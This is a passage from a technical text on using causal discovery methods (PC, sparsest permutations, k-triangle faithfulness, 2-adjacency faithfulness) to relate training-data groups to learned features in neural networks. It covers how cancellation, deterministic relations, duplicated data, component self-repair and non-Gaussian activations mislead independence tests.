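The last shape could plausibly describe how training data affects a model, with code strengthening eight features that all improve the model's score on a programming test. In simulations, the share of violations for this shape came close to the bound. Uhler and colleagues also show that for such graphs the number of runs has to grow exponentially with the number of features. When they allowed only coefficients of at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value, violations became much rarer in trees but stayed about as common in this shape, because strong effects can also cancel.

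The researcher can avoid many of these cancellations. For ten variables, the exponent is 1,032, which counts 16 arrows and 1,016 possible cancellations. All 1,016 arise when she tests code against a feature with the behaviour held fixed. The behaviour is a collider between the features, so conditioning on it opens extra paths from code to the feature, which can cancel the direct effect. If she is willing to assume that the behaviour doesn't affect the features, she can put it in a later tier, and the version of PC by Bang and colleagues will never run those tests. That leaves only the 16 arrows, and the same formula gives 0.15. Other cancellations remain possible, for instance between a feature and the behaviour when code isn't held fixed.

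### Whether training produces such coefficients

All these figures assume that coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Uhler and colleagues point out that the result depends on this assumption. Every surface passes through the point where all coefficients are zero, so coefficients concentrated near zero would produce more violations, and coefficients concentrated near −1 and 1 would produce fewer.

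Nobody seems to have measured these coefficients for deep networks. Every training example changes weights that many features share, so each data group may well affect many features slightly. Many coefficients would then be close to zero but not exactly zero, which is the worst case for strong faithfulness. If each data group instead affected only a few features, most arrows would be absent and few paths could cancel.

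Cancellation may also be more common than it would be by chance. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that it is very likely in systems that evolved or were engineered to be stable. For example, one gene may suppress another's effect so that the amount of a protein stays the same, and many biochemical pathways have such backups.

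Training could have a similar effect. Once a model closes brackets reliably, the loss does little more to change the features that help it do so. Code that strengthens one of these features might then leave another weaker than it would have been, with the behaviour almost unchanged. This is a conjecture, but the table of runs can be used to test it. If a behaviour varies much less from run to run than it would if its supporting features varied independently, those features are probably compensating for one another.

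### If the causal order is known

Most of these difficulties disappear if the researcher knows the full order of the variables. Casanellas, Petrović and Uhler (2019) explain in *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* that the earlier rule of one test per pair then works for any number of variables, as long as she holds fixed all the other variables that precede the later member of the pair. In linear models, she can do this with ordinary regression, by regressing each variable on all those before it and keeping the arrows whose coefficients differ from zero.

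In the cancellation example, the order is D, F2, F1. Regressing F2 on D gives a coefficient of 0.8, and regressing F1 on both D and F2 gives 0.4 for D and −0.5 for F2. The exact cancellation doesn't affect the result, because she never has to test D and F1 without F2. The smallest of the three partial correlations is 0.30, which she could detect with about 130 runs. Missing a weak arrow also causes fewer errors than in PC, because the graph lacks that arrow but no other arrow changes direction.

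Randomising the training data gives her only part of this order, but that part is enough to estimate the total effect. Regressing F1 on D alone correctly estimates it as zero.

It isn't enough for direct effects or for links between features. To interpret the 0.4 as a direct effect, she has to know that F2 comes before F1. In the rival process, which fits the data equally well, F1 comes first and code doesn't affect it. The same regression of F1 on D and F2 would still give 0.4, but as an artefact of conditioning on F2, which is then a collider.

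### Searching over orders

A researcher who doesn't know the order can try every possible one. *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (Raskutti and Uhler, 2013) proposes building a graph for each order with the one-test-per-pair rule and choosing the graph with the fewest arrows. This works if the true graph has fewer arrows than any other graph that satisfies the Markov condition, apart from those in its Markov equivalence class. The paper proves that this assumption is strictly weaker than restricted faithfulness.

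In an example adapted from one of theirs, code strengthens F1, F1 strengthens F2, F2 improves a test score, and code also improves the score directly. Suppose code and F1 happen to be independent given the score. An algorithm that deletes a link whenever a test finds independence will remove the arrow from code to F1. The search over orders keeps it, because every graph without that arrow needs at least two others to account for the remaining dependences.

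The method fails in the cancellation example. The order D, F2, F1 needs three arrows, while D, F1, F2 needs only two, so the method selects the wrong graph, as PC does.

Adding a second data group can reveal the problem. Suppose legal text (D2) raises F2 by 0.4 and has no direct effect on F1, and call code D1. With the data groups placed first, the features can go in only two orders. If F2 comes before F1, the graph has four arrows (D1 → F2, D2 → F2, D1 → F1 and F2 → F1). If F1 comes before F2, the graph also has four (D2 → F1, D1 → F2, D2 → F2 and F1 → F2). The tie shows that independence tests can't determine which order is right, and the true graph is one of the two candidates. PC would return the second graph with no sign of conflict, because after deleting the link between D1 and F1 it never tests D2 and F1 with both D1 and F2 held fixed.

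Ten variables have about 3.6 million possible orders, but if the two data groups are fixed at the start, only the eight features need ordering, which leaves 40,320. For larger problems, greedy methods change the order step by step as long as the graph doesn't gain arrows. Casanellas and colleagues describe one that is consistent under strictly weaker conditions than faithfulness. But *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (2022) proves that some of the simplest greedy methods do require faithfulness. The most flexible method it introduces can handle linear Gaussian data on 100 variables, with ten neighbours each, on a laptop.

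### Returning "unknown" instead of a wrong arrow

Another approach is to keep the independence tests but draw fewer conclusions from them. Spirtes and Zhang discuss a conservative version of PC that checks more than one separating set before it orients any edges. Suppose X and Y are both linked to M but not to each other. The algorithm makes M a collider only if every set that separates X and Y leaves M out. If some separating sets contain M and others don't, it marks the triple as ambiguous.

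The conservative version would prevent many of the errors that PC made in the running example with 100 runs, where it often marked F1 as a collider. It would also test whether D1 and F2 are independent given F1, usually find that they are again, and leave the triple undecided.

It doesn't help when effects cancel. In the cancellation example, D and F1 are independent with nothing held fixed but clearly dependent given F2, exactly as they would be if F2 were a collider. Spirtes and Zhang's k-triangle faithfulness rules out such cases. It concerns triangles, meaning three variables that are all linked to one another. If X, Y and M form a triangle and M is not a collider between X and Y, the assumption requires

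$$|\rho_{XY|Z}| \ge k \cdot |e_{XY}|$$

for every set Z that leaves out M, where *e* is the coefficient of the arrow between X and Y after rescaling all variables to variance 1. If M is a collider, the same must hold for every set that contains M.

The assumption allows weak arrows, but not arrows that appear much weaker than they are. When the direct effect in the example is 0.45, the total effect is 0.05, so the assumption holds only if *k* is at most 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. With the original direct effect of 0.4, it fails for every positive *k*.

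For linear Gaussian data without hidden common causes, Spirtes and Zhang prove that their method is uniformly consistent under this assumption. But they don't count a missing link as an error, and the method may return "Unknown" for any or all of the coefficients it estimates. It also needs larger conditioning sets than PC, which makes some of its tests less powerful. They admit it isn't clear that their weaker assumptions are much more likely to hold. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the approach beyond the normal distribution and notes that the assumption is sometimes stronger than ordinary faithfulness.

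How much a weak arrow matters depends on where it is. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, works out how wide a confidence interval for a total effect must be if it has to allow for errors in the graph. Suppose the researcher wants the effect of F1 on a test score, and a third feature, F3, may be either a common cause of the two or a step between them. Code acts on F1, which helps her tell: if F1 affects F3, then code does too. Two weak arrows have very different consequences:

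- If the link between F1 and F3 is weak, both graphs give nearly the same effect of F1 on the score, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Zhao calls such a link benign.
- If code affects F1 only weakly, the data can't distinguish the graphs, but the two effects still differ by a fixed amount. An interval that covers both can't shrink, however many runs she adds. Zhao calls this arrow malignant.

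She should therefore choose data groups that change the features strongly. If she is still unsure of the graph, she can report a separate interval for each candidate graph. Zhao shows that the combined set is valid and that its total length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the interval she could compute if she knew the graph.

Mazaheri and colleagues would avoid the problem by forcing variables to take chosen values. Their method can find an arrow whose effect is cancelled by other paths, as long as the effect is detectable once those paths are cut. In simulations with cancelling paths, it recovered most of the structure of ten-variable graphs, while two methods that rely on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors per graph. To use it in the cancellation example, the researcher would have to hold F2 at a fixed strength during training while she varied the amount of code. Penalising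 F2 might come close, but the penalty could also change other features.

### Neural methods run into the same problem

Many newer methods train neural networks to predict each variable from its possible causes, rather than testing for independence. They look for the graph that fits best, with a penalty for extra arrows. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) examined whether these methods also perform worse when dependences are weak.

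To get a version of λ for nonlinear data, they computed partial correlations from the ranks of the values in each simulated dataset, then found the threshold that best separated pairs that were independent in the true graph from pairs that were dependent. A low threshold means that some real dependences are hard to distinguish from independence. Even for sparse graphs with six variables, only about half the distributions were strong-faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

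The researchers then tested the neural approach under favorable conditions on 90 datasets with five variables. They used networks with the same architecture as those that had generated the data, trained separate networks for every possible set of causes, and scored every possible graph. With 250 rows, this procedure identified the right equivalence class for 26 datasets. The number rose to 34 with 2,500 rows and only 35 with 8,000. The datasets that needed 8,000 rows all had thresholds below 0.05, while those that needed only 20 rows had thresholds of around 0.2.

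Four published methods did no better on larger graphs. With ten variables, the best of them averaged about 17 errors per graph, and the methods' accuracy didn't improve consistently as the number of rows rose to 8,000. Across 90 ten-variable datasets, higher thresholds tended to go with fewer errors on average (rank correlation −0.46).

That is a moderate association, and graph density may explain part of it, because denser graphs tend to have lower thresholds and also have more arrows to get wrong. The 90 datasets also came from only 30 graphs, so they weren't fully independent. The five-variable experiment is stronger evidence, because an exhaustive search with well-matched networks still failed on most datasets. However, its data came from randomly initialised networks, and Olko and colleagues accept that real systems may behave differently. For a researcher with a few hundred training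 runs, replacing PC with one of these methods is unlikely to make up for effects that are too weak to detect.

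## When the training data or the network creates extra independences

The cancellations described so far occur only when coefficients happen to balance. Other misleading independences come from the design of the dataset or from how networks work, so they recur in every experiment of the same kind, and adding more runs does not remove them.

### When one variable determines another

The choice of input is the only source of randomness in a trained network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a causal graph in which every activation is a fixed function of the input. This causes problems when running the PC algorithm on a table with one row per input.

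Let X be a bracket feature at layer 5 of a transformer, Y the same feature at layer 6, and Z a later feature that the network computes from Y. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so Y may be almost a copy of X. Suppose that Y = f(X) exactly, for some invertible function f. The true graph is X → Y → Z, and PC finds two independences:

- X and Z are independent given Y, as the graph implies, so PC deletes their link.
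- Y and Z are independent given X, because Y can't vary once X is known, so PC deletes that link too.

Z is left with no causes. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) uses this graph to show that PC is unsound when some variables determine others. A single early feature seldom determines a later one, but a large enough set of them does, so the problem also appears when PC holds many variables fixed.

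Noise helps PC keep the link between Y and Z only if it is in Y itself. Suppose Y = X + 0.1 · e and Z = 0.5 · Y + e′, where X, e and e′ are independent with variance 1. The partial correlation of Y and Z given X is then 0.05, which takes about 4,700 rows to detect. If the coefficient of e is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.24 and about 195 rows are enough. If X determines Y exactly and only the measurement of Y is noisy, the measured Y varies given X only through measurement error, which is unrelated to Z. PC then still deletes the link between Y and Z, and it also keeps a false direct link between X and Z, as it did between code and F2 in the earlier example of a noisy F1.

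In the table of training runs, fresh seeds usually supply enough real noise, but the columns that describe the data can still determine one another. Suppose the researcher trains on 20 mixtures of data with five seeds each and adds a column for the mixture's label. The label determines the amounts of code (D1) and legal text (D2), so given the label, both are constant and independent of every feature. The label also adds no information about the features once D1 and D2 are known. PC can therefore remove every edge between the data columns and the features.

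Günther and colleagues solve this problem by changing the order of the tests. Translated to training runs, their procedure is:

1. Test the links between data groups and features, leaving the label out.
2. Test whether the label is linked to each feature, holding fixed the data groups found in the first step.
3. Test the links between features, holding fixed whatever the first two steps found.

If a link to the label survives the second step, the mixtures differ in some unrecorded way that affects the feature, such as the quality of the documents. Holding the label fixed in the third step compares runs within each mixture, which removes the effect of any hidden common cause that is the same for all runs on that mixture, but not of one that varies from seed to seed. With 20 mixtures, this reduces precision about as much as losing 19 runs would. Their consistency proof requires the number of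 mixtures to grow, so adding seeds on the same mixtures isn't a substitute for adding mixtures.

The procedure requires the label to contain more information than the amounts. If two variables determine each other, as X and Y do when f is invertible, no independence test can show which of them acts on Z, and the result depends on which one the analyst leaves out.

She can instead merge the two into one variable with two components. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with running PC on each component. In its example, one of the components X and Y is a function of the other, and both affect a third variable, Z. Componentwise PC finds no link to Z, but PC on the merged variable keeps the link. This is because the merged variable is independent of Z only if X is independent of Z and Y is independent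 of Z given X, and the first condition fails. The merged result doesn't show which component matters, but changing the activations directly could.

Tests on variables with many components need a lot of data. Ninad and colleagues found it hard to keep both kinds of error low in small samples, even with linear Gaussian data. People therefore often replace the components with an average or a total, which creates new risks. Suppose the researcher varies the amounts of Python (P) and C (C) independently, and

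F1 = P + 2C + e1

F2 = P + 2C + e2

where all the terms on the right have variance 1. The features don't affect each other, and they are independent given both P and C. If she records only total code, P + C, their partial correlation given the total is 0.33. PC would then probably report a link between the features with as few as 100 runs.

A badly chosen summary can also hide a real effect. For example, if code raises two features equally, a summary that takes the difference between them doesn't depend on code. As a safeguard, Ninad and colleagues compare the independences among the summaries with those among the full variables, and adjust the summaries until the two sets agree well enough.

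*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes other, older repairs. Some methods drop the determined variables, and a version of the PC algorithm adds tests for whether two variables carry the same information about a third.

### Duplicated data

Large text collections contain many copies of the same material, and different material can teach the same thing. Suppose a feature appears if at least one of *k* equivalent data groups is present. If *k* is at least 2, the feature still appears after any one group is removed from the full dataset. A researcher who tests each group this way could conclude that none of them matters.

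Including each group at random with probability *q* is better, because some runs will then lack the other copies. The average effect of one group is

$$P(F=1 \mid \text{group in}) - P(F=1 \mid \text{group out}) = 1 - \left[1-(1-q)^{k-1}\right] = (1-q)^{k-1}$$

which is the probability that all the other copies are missing.

| Equivalent groups | Effect at q = 0.5 | Effect at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
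| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.39 |

With ten copies and *q* = 0.5, the feature is missing from only about one run in a thousand, so there is almost no variation to explain. At *q* = 0.1, it is missing from about a third of runs, and each group correlates with it at 0.24. About 190 runs would be enough by the earlier power formula, which is only approximate for binary variables. But a model trained on a tenth of the groups may differ from the intended model in many other ways.

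The more direct remedy is to find the duplicates first and include or leave them out as one group. The group's effect is then 1. She has to do this before training, because if she includes ten copies separately at *q* = 0.5 and later adds a column for "at least one copy present", that column has the same value in 99.9% of runs.

Exact copies are easy to find, but two groups of training documents can also teach the same feature without looking alike, as code and contracts might for tracking brackets. A researcher can look for such pairs by removing each group alone and then both together. If bracket-tracking weakens only when both are gone, either group was enough to teach it.

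Attribution methods that score examples one at a time make the opposite mistake. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that most influence-based methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, and so count near-duplicates repeatedly. They instead measure how much information a group provides about a model's output in two ways. Information loss is the rise in uncertainty when we withhold the group from the full dataset, and information gain is the fall in uncertainty when we train on the group alone.

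The two can be far apart. Suppose ten examples each contain the same unknown quantity plus independent noise of variance 0.01, and the quantity has prior variance 1. Removing one of the ten loses ½ ln(1001/901), or about 0.05 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), whereas one example alone provides ½ ln(101), or about 2.3 nats. We use the first figure to judge whether we can delete the example, and the second to judge whether the model could have learned from it.

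Tailor and colleagues prove that loss and gain are nearly equal when the noise is large. In this case, with a noise variance of 100, the loss is 0.0046 and the gain is 0.0050. The two measures therefore diverge when each copy is informative enough to replace the others. Tailor and colleagues' method picks examples one at a time and recalculates the remaining uncertainty after each, so a near-copy of one already picked scores low.

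### Effects that need two groups

Now suppose a feature appears only when exactly one of two groups is present. This could happen if code and legal text each taught a clear but different convention, and the mixture left the network with neither. If she includes each group with probability 0.5, the feature has these values:

| | No legal text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 0 | 1 |
| Code | 1 | 0 |

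The feature appears in half the runs with code and half the runs without it, and the same is true of legal text. PC therefore deletes the links from both groups to the feature in its first round. Since the feature then has no links left, PC never tests whether it depends on code when legal text is held fixed, even though the two groups together determine the feature.

Making PC run that test wouldn't help if the test used partial correlation. The three ordinary correlations are all zero, so every partial correlation is zero too. The test must detect nonlinear dependence.

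This independence is a coincidence of the design. If she includes each group with probability *q*, the effect of code on the feature is (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*, which is zero only at *q* = 0.5. At *q* = 0.3 the effect is 0.4 and the correlation is 0.37, which she could detect with about 80 runs. Changing *q* to 0.3 helps only with interactions that balance at 0.5, since another interaction might balance at 0.3.

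Because she randomised the data, she can also look for interactions directly by comparing the average feature strength in the four cells. Adding code raises the average by 1 without legal text and lowers it by 1 with legal text, a difference of −2. Ten data groups form 45 pairs, so she can check them all, but at a significance level of 0.01 she should expect about one false alarm for every two full searches.

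Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, build interactions of this kind into causal discovery. The skeleton phase of PC needs every pair of directly linked variables to be dependent whatever else we hold fixed. Marx and colleagues also accept a dependence that appears only among three variables. They call X "2-associated" with the pair {Y, Z} if, for every set S of the remaining variables:

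- X and Y are dependent given S and Z;
- X and Z are dependent given S and Y;
- Y and Z are dependent given S and X.

The 2-association between X and the pair Y and Z is strict if, in addition, X is independent of Y given some set of other variables and independent of Z given some set, possibly a different one. 2-adjacency faithfulness assumes that if X and Y are directly linked, either they are dependent given every set of other variables, or X is strictly 2-associated with a pair that contains Y. Both members of that pair must be direct causes of X, direct effects of X, or other direct causes of those effects.

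Every 2-association provably contains a collider. But when each pair of the three variables is independent, as in the example, the independences don't show which variable is the collider, so three graphs fit them equally well. The researcher knows that the code and legal text came before the feature, so the feature must be the collider, with both arrows pointing into it.

Time order isn't enough if the interaction involves two features, for instance if F2 appears when exactly one of code and F1 is present. Marx and colleagues have a rule for such cases that uses a fourth variable. Suppose web text also affects F2 but is unrelated to code and F1. Then F2 is the collider if web text becomes dependent on code once we hold F1 and F2 fixed, and on F1 once we hold code and F2 fixed, whatever other variables we also hold fixed. If web text instead affected F1, one of the two causes of F2, the rule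 couldn't orient any of the links.

The assumption doesn't cover features that depend on three groups jointly but on no pair of them. It also allows graphs with unnecessary arrows, which Marx and colleagues suggest excluding by also requiring minimality. Their algorithm based on the assumption finds the variables closely connected to a given one but doesn't recover the whole graph. Someone who controls the training data will usually learn more from the four-cell comparison.

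### Totals that cannot vary

A researcher who divides a fixed number of tokens among code, legal text and web text makes their shares dependent on one another. If *K* shares have equal variances and equal correlations ρ, the variance of their sum is

$$K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2 = 0$$

so ρ = −1/(*K* − 1). Three shares correlate at −0.5. Holding one of them fixed, the other two have a partial correlation of −1, which violates the upper bound in Kalisch and Bühlmann's condition A4 and makes Fisher's z infinite.

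PC can then miss a real cause. Suppose only code affects F1. PC correctly deletes the links from legal text and web text to F1 when it holds code fixed. But legal text and web text are still linked to code, so PC also tests code and F1 with both of them held fixed. The share of code can't vary in that test, so a perfect test would find independence, and PC would delete the link between F1 and its only cause. The partial correlation is 0/0, so a real program's result depends on how it handles rounding errors.

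Leaving out one share lets the algorithm run but changes what the arrows mean. Let each share *s* have its own effect *b* on F1:

F1 = b₁ · s(code) + b₂ · s(legal) + b₃ · s(web) + e

Replacing the web share with one minus the other two gives

F1 = b₃ + (b₁ − b₃) · s(code) + (b₂ − b₃) · s(legal) + e

If legal text and web text strengthen F1 equally, the coefficient of legal text is zero and PC finds no link, although removing both would weaken F1. If legal text has no effect but web text does, PC finds a link from legal text to F1. Both results are correct about the effect of replacing web text with legal text, but wrong about the effect of adding legal text.

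To study the effect of adding data, she needs an additive design like Petty and colleagues', with each amount drawn independently and no fixed total. She shouldn't include the total as another column, because the amounts would determine it and the same problem would return.

Some sparse autoencoders make a fixed number of units active on every input, so when one unit becomes active, another must become inactive. In the work of Meherab and colleagues described earlier, 13 of 256 units were active. If all 256 were equally likely to be active, each pair would correlate at only −0.004, which is too weak to detect with a few hundred inputs. But if only five units varied on a certain kind of text, and the rest were always on or always off, those five would correlate at −0.25 on average, whatever the network was doing. An autoencoder that lets the number of active units vary avoids this, as does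 a separate probe for each feature.

### Components that compensate

Researchers often test whether part of a network matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average or its output on an unrelated text. The model's behaviour sometimes changes less than they expect because other components partly compensate.

McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time and tracked the score of the model's preferred next word. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network,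 which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies what happens when single attention heads are removed while a model processes ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's lost contribution. Normalisation, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size, may account for 30% of it. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left even if no other component responds.

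Newer work questions whether the remaining components respond to the loss at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually: λ = 1 leaves it intact, λ = 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and λ = −1 reverses it. The contribution of another neuron or direction *r* to the verdict then followed a straight line:

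$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A direction with a negative slope opposes the main signal even in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like a repair. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two intermediate values well. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and they tested only one task in these four models. They also found the pattern in seven of ten attention heads on a different task in GPT-2 Small, but it may not explain all the noisy self-repair that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

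A standing brake is a second path with the opposite sign, so it can produce the cancellation described in the previous section. A true backup is harder to find with causal discovery. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, the output is *x* + *b*. Normally *x* equals the input *u* and the backup *b* is zero, but if something disturbs *x*, *b* equals *u*. In a table of ordinary inputs, *b* is always zero, and no independence test can link a constant to anything. Only an intervention on *x* will reveal the backup.

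*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses such interventions to search for backups. It removes the main circuit for a task and looks for components that matter only after the removal. A component's importance therefore depends on which other components are still in place, just as a duplicated document's importance depends on whether its copies are still in the training data.

### Whether retraining compensates too

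Before Mazaheri and colleagues, Andersen (2013) argued in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that self-regulating systems are likely to violate faithfulness. Exact cancellations have measure zero, but so do the rational numbers, and we meet those constantly because we don't draw numbers at random. Organisms whose mechanisms balance are more likely to survive, so balanced coefficients become common.

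Andersen's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's salinity changes with the tides. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells and a mantle that can seal itself off keep their internal salinity steady. External and internal salinity are therefore independent over the range the animals normally meet, although several causal paths connect them. Varying the external salinity more within this range would not reveal the link. Similarly, if a network trained without code compensated by learning more from contracts, the researcher might have to remove both from the training data before bracket-tracking weakened.

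People can also create the balance. Weinberger notes Cartwright and Hoover's earlier argument that cancellation is probable when a policymaker aims for it. Similarly, a developer who adds more safety examples whenever a dataset contains more risky material could make the risky material look unrelated to harmful behaviour. Drawing the two amounts independently removes this cause of cancellation, but the training process could still compensate.

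Self-repair in a finished model is weak evidence for that kind of compensation. These ablation experiments change only the activations, whereas retraining on different data changes the weights. A model might have learned both its bracket feature and the backup for it from code, in which case training without code would remove both. A model with no backup might still have learned to track brackets from contracts if its training data had contained no code. The findings of Ahmad and colleagues weaken the inference further, because a brake with a fixed strength doesn't show that training tends to keep the behaviour constant.

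The researcher can test for the two kinds of compensation separately. She trains some models with code and others without it, then measures how well each closes brackets with F1 intact and with F1 switched off. If the models trained without code have a weak F1 but close brackets as well as the others, something else took over during training. If switching off F1 also badly harms bracket closing in the models trained with code, those models had no adequate backup, so the replacement must have developed because the code was missing.

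She can also apply the idea behind *Conditional Co-Ablation* to the training data. After finding the data group with the largest effect on a feature, she leaves it out of every run and randomises the remaining groups again. Any group whose effect is now clearly larger can partly replace the first one. This requires a second set of training runs, but it can reveal sources that the first set missed.

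## When the data are not Gaussian, and what can replace partial correlation

Zero partial correlation guarantees conditional independence only if the variables are jointly normal, which is part of condition A1 in Kalisch and Bühlmann's theorem. Most checks of this condition in neural networks measure how one trained model's activations are distributed across many inputs. Each row of the researcher's table is a training run, so she needs to know how feature strengths are distributed across runs. Either distribution can be close to normal while the other is far from it.

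### Activations across inputs

Kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme values are more common. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, measured it in BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, after fine-tuning the model to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Kurtosis rose from 9 at the input to 271 in layer 11, based on 64 examples and a single seed.

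The kurtosis of 271 may reflect differences between channels, the 768 numbers that make up each activation in BERT-base, rather than heavy tails in any one channel. Kaliaperumal doesn't say whether the calculation pooled the channels. In layer 11, the top 1% of channels held 55% of the total squared activation. If every channel were normal with mean zero, the pooled values would have a kurtosis of about 91 with the 55% split equally among the top channels, and about 700 with nearly all of it in one channel. Since 271 falls between these values, it is compatible with all 768 channels being normal.

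*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calculated kurtosis across channels, one token at a time. GPT-2 models trained with Adam, the usual kind of optimiser, had a kurtosis of 140, while models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had about 3. Adam keeps separate running averages for each parameter, which favours the channels' own axes. An optimiser that first rotates the gradients removed the outliers. A feature is usually a direction across many channels, so its activation can be much closer to normal than these figures suggest.

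*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measured the distribution of each channel over inputs. In most of the 454 layers it examined, from models of language, images, proteins and genomes, kurtosis exceeded the normal value by less than about 0.3. The exceptions included two protein models, with an excess of 1.11 in layer 29 of ESM3 and above 3 in the first layers of ESM2-650M. Even a modest excess affects the extreme values. Along a typical random direction in that ESM3 layer, the largest of 100,000 activations was 8.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.3 for normal data.

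These results don't extend to features. The activation along a random direction is a weighted sum of many channels, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution even when the individual channels are not normally distributed. Researchers choose a feature's direction because it is active on some inputs and inactive on most, so its activations are not normally distributed.

The units of a sparse autoencoder are the extreme case. The autoencoders of Simon and colleagues kept the 64 most active of 8,192 units on each input and set the rest to zero, so the average unit was zero on more than 99% of inputs. A unit that switches on at a constant level for one input in 128 has a kurtosis of 126. Correlations between such units also cannot be far below zero. If two units each respond to one input in 128, and never to the same one, their correlation is only −0.008, which takes about 188,000 inputs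 to detect. Some units never switch on. These made up 72% of the units in an autoencoder trained on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, so most columns in a table of its units would be constant.

### Feature strengths across training runs

The closest evidence on variation between runs concerns skills, not features. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with random weights. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 5% exam questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some models scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every model scored about 25% or higher.

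The models' loss on these questions, which varies continuously, also formed separate clusters, so the split did not come from marking answers as right or wrong. The same models' loss on ordinary training text had a single peak. Small models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions also split. When 10% of their training sentences favoured the correct grammatical rule, some models scored 0% on new kinds of sentence and others scored 80% to 100%, depending on whether they had learned the rule or a shortcut based on word order.

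A feature's strength may behave differently, because a model could represent the right answer and still fail on format. In that case, the distribution of probe accuracy across runs might have only one peak. On the other hand, the Qwen runs shared nearly all their starting weights, so fully separate runs could vary more.

When a feature's strength has two peaks, its relationship to the training data can also be nonlinear. If more code makes a feature more likely to appear, instead of making it steadily stronger, its average strength rises along an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. Suppose F1 is present in a run if 0.9 · D1 + 0.44 · e1 > 0, and F2 if 0.9 · D1 + 0.44 · e2 > 0, where D1 is the amount of code, and D1, e1 and e2 are independent normal variables with variance 1. The two features are independent given D1, but their partial correlation is 0.18. With about 370 runs, PC would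 wrongly link F1 and F2 80% of the time.

Data groups that are either included in a training run or left out also break the Gaussian condition, but this does limited harm. If the researcher holds one such group fixed, subtracting a straight-line fit removes the group's whole effect on the average feature strength, because a line can pass exactly through two averages. With several groups held fixed, this works only if their effects add together. For example, if code strengthens a feature only in runs without legal text, the fit leaves part of their joint effect behind.

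### Why very wide networks do not help

Networks do produce normal distributions in one well-studied setting. In a randomly initialised network with *n* units per layer, each unit receives

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\sigma(z_j)$$

where the *zⱼ* are the inputs to the previous layer's units, σ is the activation function, and the weights W and biases b are independent normal draws. This is a sum of many terms, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as *n* grows. The units within a layer also become independent of one another. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, shows that the first layer is exactly normal at any width, and that later layers deviate from normality by amounts of order 1/*n*.

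The randomness here comes from the initial weights, and the inputs are fixed. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) use the same limit in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* to work out when a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. The corresponding table would have one row per untrained network, and these networks have learned nothing from code or legal text.

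Training doesn't change this in the standard form of the limit. It adjusts the network's output, but the change in each hidden unit shrinks to zero as the width grows, so the network never learns new features and the training data cannot affect F1. Other ways of scaling the weights and the learning rate let very wide networks learn features, but their hidden units are then generally no longer normally distributed.

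Real networks also have a finite width, and their units can depend on one another in ways that standard correlation measures miss. *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) proves this for untrained networks whose weights are independent and symmetric around zero. From the second layer on, two units in the same layer are dependent, but their ordinary correlation and the two usual rank correlations are all zero. Both units add up the same activations from the layer below. When these are large, both units are likely to be far from zero, but knowing the sign of one does not help predict the sign of the other. In simulations with 2 to 10 units per layer, adding units weakened the dependence.

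### Where partial correlation goes wrong

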